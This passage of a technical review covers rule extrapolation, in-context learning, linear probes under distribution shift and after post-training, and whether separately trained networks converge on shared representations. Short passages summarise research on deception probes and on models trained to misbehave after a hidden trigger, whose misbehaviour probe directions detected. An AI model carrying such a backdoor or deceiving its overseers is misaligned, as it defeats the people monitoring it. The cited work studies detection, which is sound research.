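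The paper compares the transformers' score of 43.7 per cent with zero for untrained networks. A network that always ended the string immediately would be a harder baseline. It would score 27.5 per cent, because 69 of the 251 prompts already contain four of each letter. The transformers beat this baseline by only 16.2 percentage points.

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, tested five architectures on six languages, with five seeds each. The table gives results for a transformer, an LSTM (an older recurrent network) and Mamba (a newer recurrent design) on four of the languages. The last column shows the results of choosing every token at random.

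| Language | Rule to keep | Transformer | LSTM | Mamba | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | Equal numbers | 65.7% | 37.6% | 29.6% | 15.4% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Equal numbers | 18.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets match | 98.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 12.7% |
| bs, then an even number of as | Even number of as | 6.7% | 100% | 95.9% | 50.0% |

On aⁿbⁿ, the transformer extrapolated best even though its test loss was slightly higher than the other models' (0.022 against 0.019), while Mamba barely beat the strategy of stopping immediately. Each score is the highest that model reached, which may partly explain why the transformer did better than in the earlier experiment. In the last row, the transformer also followed the rule on only 15.8 per cent of ordinary prompts, so its failure isn't limited to impossible ones.

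Mészáros and colleagues also describe an ideal predictor that gives simpler explanations of the data more starting weight. The weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for an explanation. By Bayes' rule, two explanations that give the training data the same probability keep the same relative weight however much data arrives. If one program is ten bits longer, its explanation stays 1,024 times less likely, and this ratio determines the prediction for impossible prompts. Nobody can compute such a predictor exactly, but the transformer learned the rules for aⁿbⁿ in the order that a preference for simplicity suggests. It learned first that a's come before b's, then that their numbers are equal.

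### In-context learning at almost no cost in loss

In-context learning is the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt, without a change to the weights. Xie and colleagues proved in 2022 that an exact predictor has this ability for text from a mixture of hidden Markov models. Each document has a hidden concept, such as nationality, which determines the Markov model that generates it. A prompt consists of n examples, such as "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", separated by a special token and followed by an unfinished example. Under certain assumptions, the predictor's most likely next token is the correct answer once n is large enough.

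Reizinger and colleagues construct a second distribution that differs from the exact one only after prompts of this form. After these prompts, it sets the probabilities of the two most likely answers close to their average, with the wrong answer slightly ahead. The correct answer keeps at least about half its original probability, so the KL divergence after each such prompt is at most about log 2 nats. These prompts are rare because the special token has to appear at n regularly spaced positions. If each appearance has a probability of at most c, the overall KL divergence is at most about cⁿ log 2 nats. With c = 0.1 and n = 10 examples, that is 7 × 10⁻¹¹ nats.

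The proposition covers one value of n at a time, and the altered model still answers correctly when given n − 1 examples. But also altering the answers for every number of examples above n would raise the limit only to cⁿ log 2/(1 − c). A model could therefore lose the ability on all long prompts with almost no increase in loss.

Real transformers do learn in context, even small ones whose loss is clearly above the minimum. Web text also contains many quizzes, tables and glossaries, so prompts made of examples may be much more common than in the proof. The proposition shows only that low loss is not enough to explain in-context learning.

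### Addition and Kripke's sceptic

The philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has never added numbers of 57 or more. All of this person's past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The past sums don't determine which rule the person was following. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the same argument to the training data of language models. If the training distribution contains only numbers of up to 15 digits, even unlimited data from it doesn't determine the sums of 16-digit numbers.

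Researchers fine-tuned several open models on addition and tested them on longer numbers. Some versions also had either position markers that help align the digits or auxiliary training with numerical features.

| Model and longest training number | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, with numerical features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
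| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with position markers | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The position markers make the correct extension much easier to learn, though they don't supply a method for carrying digits. This supports the view that a model's behavior outside the training range depends on its biases.

In the plain Llama model, a linear probe recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 10 per cent. With numerical features, the probe succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time, but the model still failed on numbers three or four digits longer. Making a relevant variable easy to recover linearly is therefore not enough for the rule to extend, although the last digit is only a small part of a long sum. Barman and colleagues note that their test doesn't separate difficulty in representing long numbers from difficulty in adding them.

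### Directions on uncovered prompts

Linear identifiability relates two networks' embeddings by a single matrix only for contexts that occur in the training distribution. On other contexts, the embeddings can differ in any way. Unembeddings don't depend on the context, so if g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) are parallel, they stay parallel for every prompt, and moving an embedding along their common direction still raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man".

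The theorem doesn't guarantee where the embedding of an uncovered prompt lies along this direction. A probe built from the unembeddings would still measure the network's own odds of female against male words, but those odds might be unrelated to the prompt's meaning.

Studies of probes under distribution shift usually address a narrower problem. They train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, but the language model may have seen text similar to both during pre-training. Many report the AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a probe that scores every negative example above every positive one has an AUC of 0.

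If an early layer represents whether a city and a country belong together, but not whether the statement is true, a probe for truth would work perfectly on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" but get both wrong once "not" is added. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern. Probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated facts was about 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the probes worked on negated facts too.

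Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Across four base models, the probes' AUC was 0.878 to 0.931 on held-out types of request, but only 0.669 to 0.840 on requests from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The AUC of a text-only classifier fell from 0.728 to 0.640, so in some models the probes lost much of their advantage over it. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the original harmful requests caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the new ones.

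How well a probe holds up depends on the kind of shift. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register left the truth direction largely intact, but changing the corpus broke it, even when both corpora were collections of exam questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

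Such failures can occur even when the network has a suitable direction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes for deception in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but were fragile under distribution shift. After training on more varied styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. A widely usable direction therefore existed, but the narrow training set had not been enough to find it. Other concepts may have no such direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that a model has many directions for truth, some general and others specific to one domain.

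None of these studies establishes that its test prompts were improbable during pre-training. The aⁿbⁿ networks would allow a direct test of whether the linear structure extends to impossible prompts such as abaa. Researchers could train a probe on valid prompts to predict the difference between the numbers of as and bs, then measure its accuracy on impossible ones.

### Concept directions after post-training

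The theorems describe a network at the end of pre-training. Later training changes the weights, so any linear structure in a deployed model must have survived that training or formed again during it.

The size of this change can't be predicted from the pre-training loss, because networks with different parameters can compute the same function (parameter non-identifiability). Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. A small gradient step on a new task changes the product of the weights in proportion to the sum of their squares, which is 2 for (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1). The same fine-tuning therefore initially changes the second network's output about 50 times as fast as the first's.

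*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. They defined the truthfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. This direction was very similar before and after post-training, and they could also use the base model's direction to intervene on the post-trained model.

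The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. The post-trained model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had limited effect in the post-trained one. This is probably because pre-training already teaches a model to distinguish true from false statements, while refusal develops largely during post-training.

Du and colleagues also found where each model processes facts by copying activations from a true statement into a false one. In the Llama family, the maps of influential positions before and after post-training correlated at 0.979 to 0.998. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but those copied in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones.

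Tsatsos measured how much accuracy each base model's probe loses when applied unchanged to two successors: the developer's instruction-tuned model and a model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (the distilled model). He also measured how far the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one rotates.

| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on distilled | Rotation | AUC on instruction-tuned | Rotation |
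|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The probes lost almost no AUC, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change. On OR-Bench, changing the model lowered the AUC by at most 0.015, whereas changing the dataset had lowered it by 0.09 to 0.24. Modest losses are still possible because the sample is small and the widest confidence interval extends to a drop of 0.045.

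If the activations form two equal, round Gaussian clouds, a rotation of θ should reduce the separation between the two classes to cos θ of its original value. For the distilled models, 82 to 86 per cent of the separation should therefore remain, but 88 to 98 per cent remained for the probes. Part of the rotation may be perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Another 38 directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

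Reinforcement learning alone changed the available models too little to provide a test. In a preliminary run, the cosine similarity between each prompt's activations before and after reinforcement learning was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distillation. These checkpoints came from small open models, so the result may not hold for longer reinforcement learning on larger models.

The survival of these probes is not evidence for linear identifiability, because the theorem allows a different linear map between any two networks and so gives no reason to expect an unchanged probe to work in both. The theorem also concerns the vector just before the softmax, whereas these probes mostly read middle layers. A simpler explanation is that each successor started from the base model's weights. A 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos, fits this explanation. The researchers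 trained models to misbehave after a trigger and found directions that detected the misbehaviour. These directions carried over between models with different hidden goals but the same base model, and failed across different base models.

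## How similar separately trained networks are

Networks that start from different random weights have no common origin, unlike a base model and its fine-tuned successors, so comparing them tests the transfer argument's conclusion more directly. If the argument's premises hold approximately, a linear map should approximately convert one network's embeddings into those of another trained on the same data. Such a map could also exist for other reasons, even if the premises fail.

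### Retraining small networks

Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem in 2020, first on points in a plane divided into 18 classes by direction from the centre. They trained one network on these classes and used its predictions as the labels for the test, so a network of the same architecture could fit the labels exactly. They then trained two networks of that architecture on these labels, starting from different random weights. The mean canonical correlation between the networks' two-dimensional embeddings reached its maximum after about 4,000 steps, and the embeddings were linearly related apart from estimation noise.

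The second test used photographs from CIFAR-10. The networks received a patch from the top half of an image and had to pick out the matching bottom-half patch from among patches of other images. The embeddings had 64 dimensions. Linear similarity between separately trained networks rose during training, and was higher with more training images or wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. Each comparison of dataset sizes and widths used five pairs of networks.

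We would expect these trends if similarity grows as premises 1 to 3 come closer to being true. However, the comparisons relate similarity to network size, data and training time, not to how closely the two networks' predictions agree.

In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues measured both how similar networks' embeddings were and how close their predictions were. The inputs were again points in a plane, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels. Each label covered one slice of the plane and the slice opposite. The networks had two-dimensional embeddings and three hidden layers of 16 to 256 units, and the researchers trained networks from 20 random seeds per setting. As width increased, the log-likelihood variance distance between networks fell and varied less across pairs, and the embeddings became more similar.

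The bound connecting this distance to the embeddings is informative only when the distance is below 0.25. The two quantities seemed to decrease together even at larger distances, so the distance tracks similarity better in practice than the bound guarantees.

Nielsen and colleagues kept only networks with accuracy above 90 per cent. With six labels, this left 16 of the 20 networks at width 16 and all 20 at width 256. Wider networks may have come closer to the best fit, and the experiment doesn't separate that explanation from a direct effect of width.

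The task may also favour agreement because, unlike text, it has borders between labels. Each label's slice borders the slices of particular other labels, and points on either side of a border tend to get similar embeddings, which limits how the network can rearrange the labels. Even on images, the CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings had some freedom and placed several classes in different orders.

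### Pre-trained networks

Roeder and colleagues also compared the four released sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and collected vectors from the last layer and three earlier ones. After reducing these to between 16 and 768 main directions, they averaged the canonical correlations over all pairs of models. The last layers were much more similar across models than the earlier ones. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, although the four models have different embedding widths and make different predictions.

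Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained independently on the same data. For each pair, they found the best map from one network's vectors to the other's and measured the remaining error as a fraction of the diameter of the vector space. A permutation only reorders coordinates, a rigid map can rotate, reflect and rescale, and a linear map can also stretch and shear. The masked autoencoders in the table learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. One of the two pairs contains models of different sizes.

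| Pair | Permutation | Rigid map | Linear map | Error removed by going from permutation to linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 40% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 82% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 78% |
| ResNet-18 classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 54% |

Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent. But the theorem for exact optima implies an error of zero, and a linear map improved the alignment of the Pythia pair less than that of any other pair in the table. The error of 0.131 is also hard to interpret, because if the diameter is the largest distance between any two vectors, a few extreme vectors can make all the errors look small.

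The Pythia result shows that separately trained language models share a good deal of linear structure. Nelson and colleagues didn't report how far the models' predictions diverged, so the result doesn't show how the shared structure depends on those predictions.

### Convergence across models and modalities

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever their architecture or type of data. For their main evidence, they compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption according to the language model. They then calculated mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the average share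 of neighbours in the two lists that come from the same pairs. This overlap rose as the language models became more capable.

The alignment trend depended from the start on the choice of similarity score. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes Huh and colleagues as finding only "a very weak trend of alignment between models" with centred kernel alignment (CKA), even within one type of data.

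Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways larger models can appear more similar by chance. The first is width. Given n samples of two independent sets of d coordinates, each with variance 1, the squared sample covariances between the sets add up to d²/(n − 1) on average. For unrelated Gaussian data with d below n, the d squared canonical correlations have the same expected sum, so they average d/(n − 1). With 1,024 samples, this is 0.06 for 64 dimensions, 0.25 for 256 and 0.75 for 768.

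Depth can also inflate similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above their average.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption belongs to which image and redid the whole calculation, including the search over layers. They set the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero and rescaled the scores above it so that the maximum stayed at 1. For example, if the raw score is 0.40 and this percentile is 0.30, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

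Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which items are near each other, but not on distances or overall geometry.

Embedding width can't explain the trends in the small retraining experiments, because both groups widened the hidden layers but kept the embeddings at 64 or two dimensions. Both also compared embeddings from a fixed layer instead of searching for the best match.

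### Disagreement about what converges

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared nearest-neighbour overlap with CKA. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores exact distances. It connects all the items in each model's space with a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and counts the links the two trees share.

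On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968. The correlation may be high partly because the tree also depends on local structure. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and two items can share such a link, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. A parameter τ set how sharply the weight fell. A 10 per cent difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.91 with τ = 1, to 0.39 with τ = 0.1, and to almost zero with τ = 0.01. The table gives the average score as a share of the unweighted score.

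| Strictness | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test lowers any score unless the distances match exactly, so the fall alone is weak evidence. More importantly, the rise in scores with capability also flattened. So as capability increased, the models agreed more on which items to link, but the lengths of those links converged much less.

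Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement on neighbours. In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 per cent of the set, and some may have little to do with the item. Two models can then choose the same neighbours because the set contains no better matches. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap remained stable when they increased the number of neighbours along with the set, so the models agree on broad categories and much less on detail.

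Pairs of models for the same type of data kept a high overlap in the larger sets, so adding items does not automatically cause the sharp fall. The fall limits the claim about images and text, but separately trained language models may still agree in detail. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with capability levelled off for recent language models.

### Scores that ignore different changes

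Linear identifiability doesn't predict how similar a vision model and a language model will be, because they have different inputs and outputs. It also allows one network to stretch directions that another doesn't, which some of these scores count as disagreement.

Stretching an arrangement of items along one coordinate can change their nearest neighbours, even though the original and stretched arrangements have an mCCA of 1. For example, if three items lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. Multiplying the first coordinate by 4 moves the second item to (4, 0) and makes the third the nearest. Arrangements can also have the same neighbours but differ in direction. Items spaced evenly along a line can have the same neighbours as items spaced evenly along a semicircle, although steps that are parallel on the line point in different directions on the semicircle.

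| Score | Changes that don't affect it | Rise with capability, vision against language, after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation after reduction to main directions | Most invertible linear maps | Largely disappears |
| CKA | Rotations and uniform scaling | Largely disappears |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that preserves each item's neighbours | Remains |
| Spanning-tree overlap | Any change that preserves the order of distances | Remains |
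| Either overlap with matching distances | Rotations and uniform scaling | Flattens as the test becomes stricter |

The score in the first row is the most relevant to the transfer argument, but it needs many more samples than dimensions. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular concept carries over. The distilled bird classifiers, for example, lost attribute accuracy at an mCCA of 0.99.

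### Agreement and truth

Agreement between runs is evidence for statistical identifiability, but it can't establish structural identifiability, because two networks may have the same error. For example, networks with too few dimensions may all drop the same weak concept. The Delphi language models also seem to share most of their errors, since averaging many runs would remove only a small part of their excess loss.

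Testing structural identifiability requires data whose true factors are known. Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on four such image datasets, where the factors are properties such as an object's colour or position. They then applied independent component analysis (ICA), which rescales and rotates the learned coordinates to make them as statistically independent as possible. The table shows modularity, which is 1 when each coordinate encodes only one true factor.

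| Dataset | Autoencoder | With ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rendered shapes (Shapes3D) | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Rendered living room (Falcor3D) | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Rendered kitchen (Isaac3D) | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Real images of a robot setup (MPI3D) | 0.42 | 0.44 |

ICA applies only a linear map, so the large gains suggest that the first three autoencoders had already encoded many of the factors in mixed directions. The gain almost disappeared on the only dataset of real images. Nelson and colleagues also used the known factors to choose the training settings, so these are best-case results.

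They applied the same method to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They trained a classifier to detect whether researchers had disabled a particular gene, then tested it on images from plates not used in training. For the gene EIF3H, its AUROC was 0.682 with the original coordinates, 0.724 after rescaling and 0.749 after ICA. Across six genes, the rotation found by ICA raised AUROC by 0.004 to 0.025 over rescaling alone, while a random rotation usually lowered it.

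The classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when a biological effect lies along a single axis. A rotation would not help a linear probe with no penalty on its weights. The experiment is evidence about useful axes in one network, not about agreement between networks. The true biological variables remain unknown.

### Circles and fractured concepts

Some concepts have no single direction, even in networks that predict well. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday differ in direction by 154 degrees. Adding a fixed vector therefore can't take every day to the next, although one rotation matrix can.

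When a network represents the days of the week as a circle, a linear probe can separate the weekend from the weekdays because Saturday and Sunday are next to each other. In the plane of the circle, it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. Such circles contradict the claim that every concept is represented by a single direction, but they don't contradict linear identifiability.

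Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) present a different kind of counter-evidence in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture. An open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder had produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network without changing what it computes, and used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same picture.

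The picture shows a network's output for every possible input, so the two networks agree on every input, not just on average. Each hidden unit also produces a picture, which lets researchers see how the network builds up its output. The evolved network largely reused one component for each regularity, such as a symmetry. In the trained network, several unconnected pieces represented one concept and interfered with other concepts. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation.

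A probe can miss that a network encodes one concept along different directions in different contexts. Suppose a network encodes plural along one direction in French texts and along a perpendicular direction in English texts. A probe that adds the two coordinates identifies plurals perfectly in both languages, even though the French and English steps from singular to plural have a cosine of 0 and moving an embedding along the French direction has no effect in an English text. The probe's success shows that the concept is readable, but not that the network uses a single direction for it or that a theorem about optimal prediction explains why it is readable.

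The skull networks differ in their hidden layers, and equal outputs guarantee little about those layers, so the networks don't contradict the theorems about last-layer embeddings. They also come from two different training methods, so they don't show that two runs of gradient descent would differ as much. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that their findings extend to large language models.

Networks trained separately by gradient descent may resemble each other internally more than their outputs require. *Learning the identity* (2026) found that, in simple models, stochastic gradient descent tended to divide a function between layers in characteristic ways, whatever the starting point, and attributed this to noise in the gradients. The experiments used fresh samples at every step and a constant learning rate, and the paper left adaptive optimizers such as Adam for future work. If the same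 effect occurs in language models, two runs could have similar hidden layers because they share an optimizer, even where their predictions do not determine those layers.
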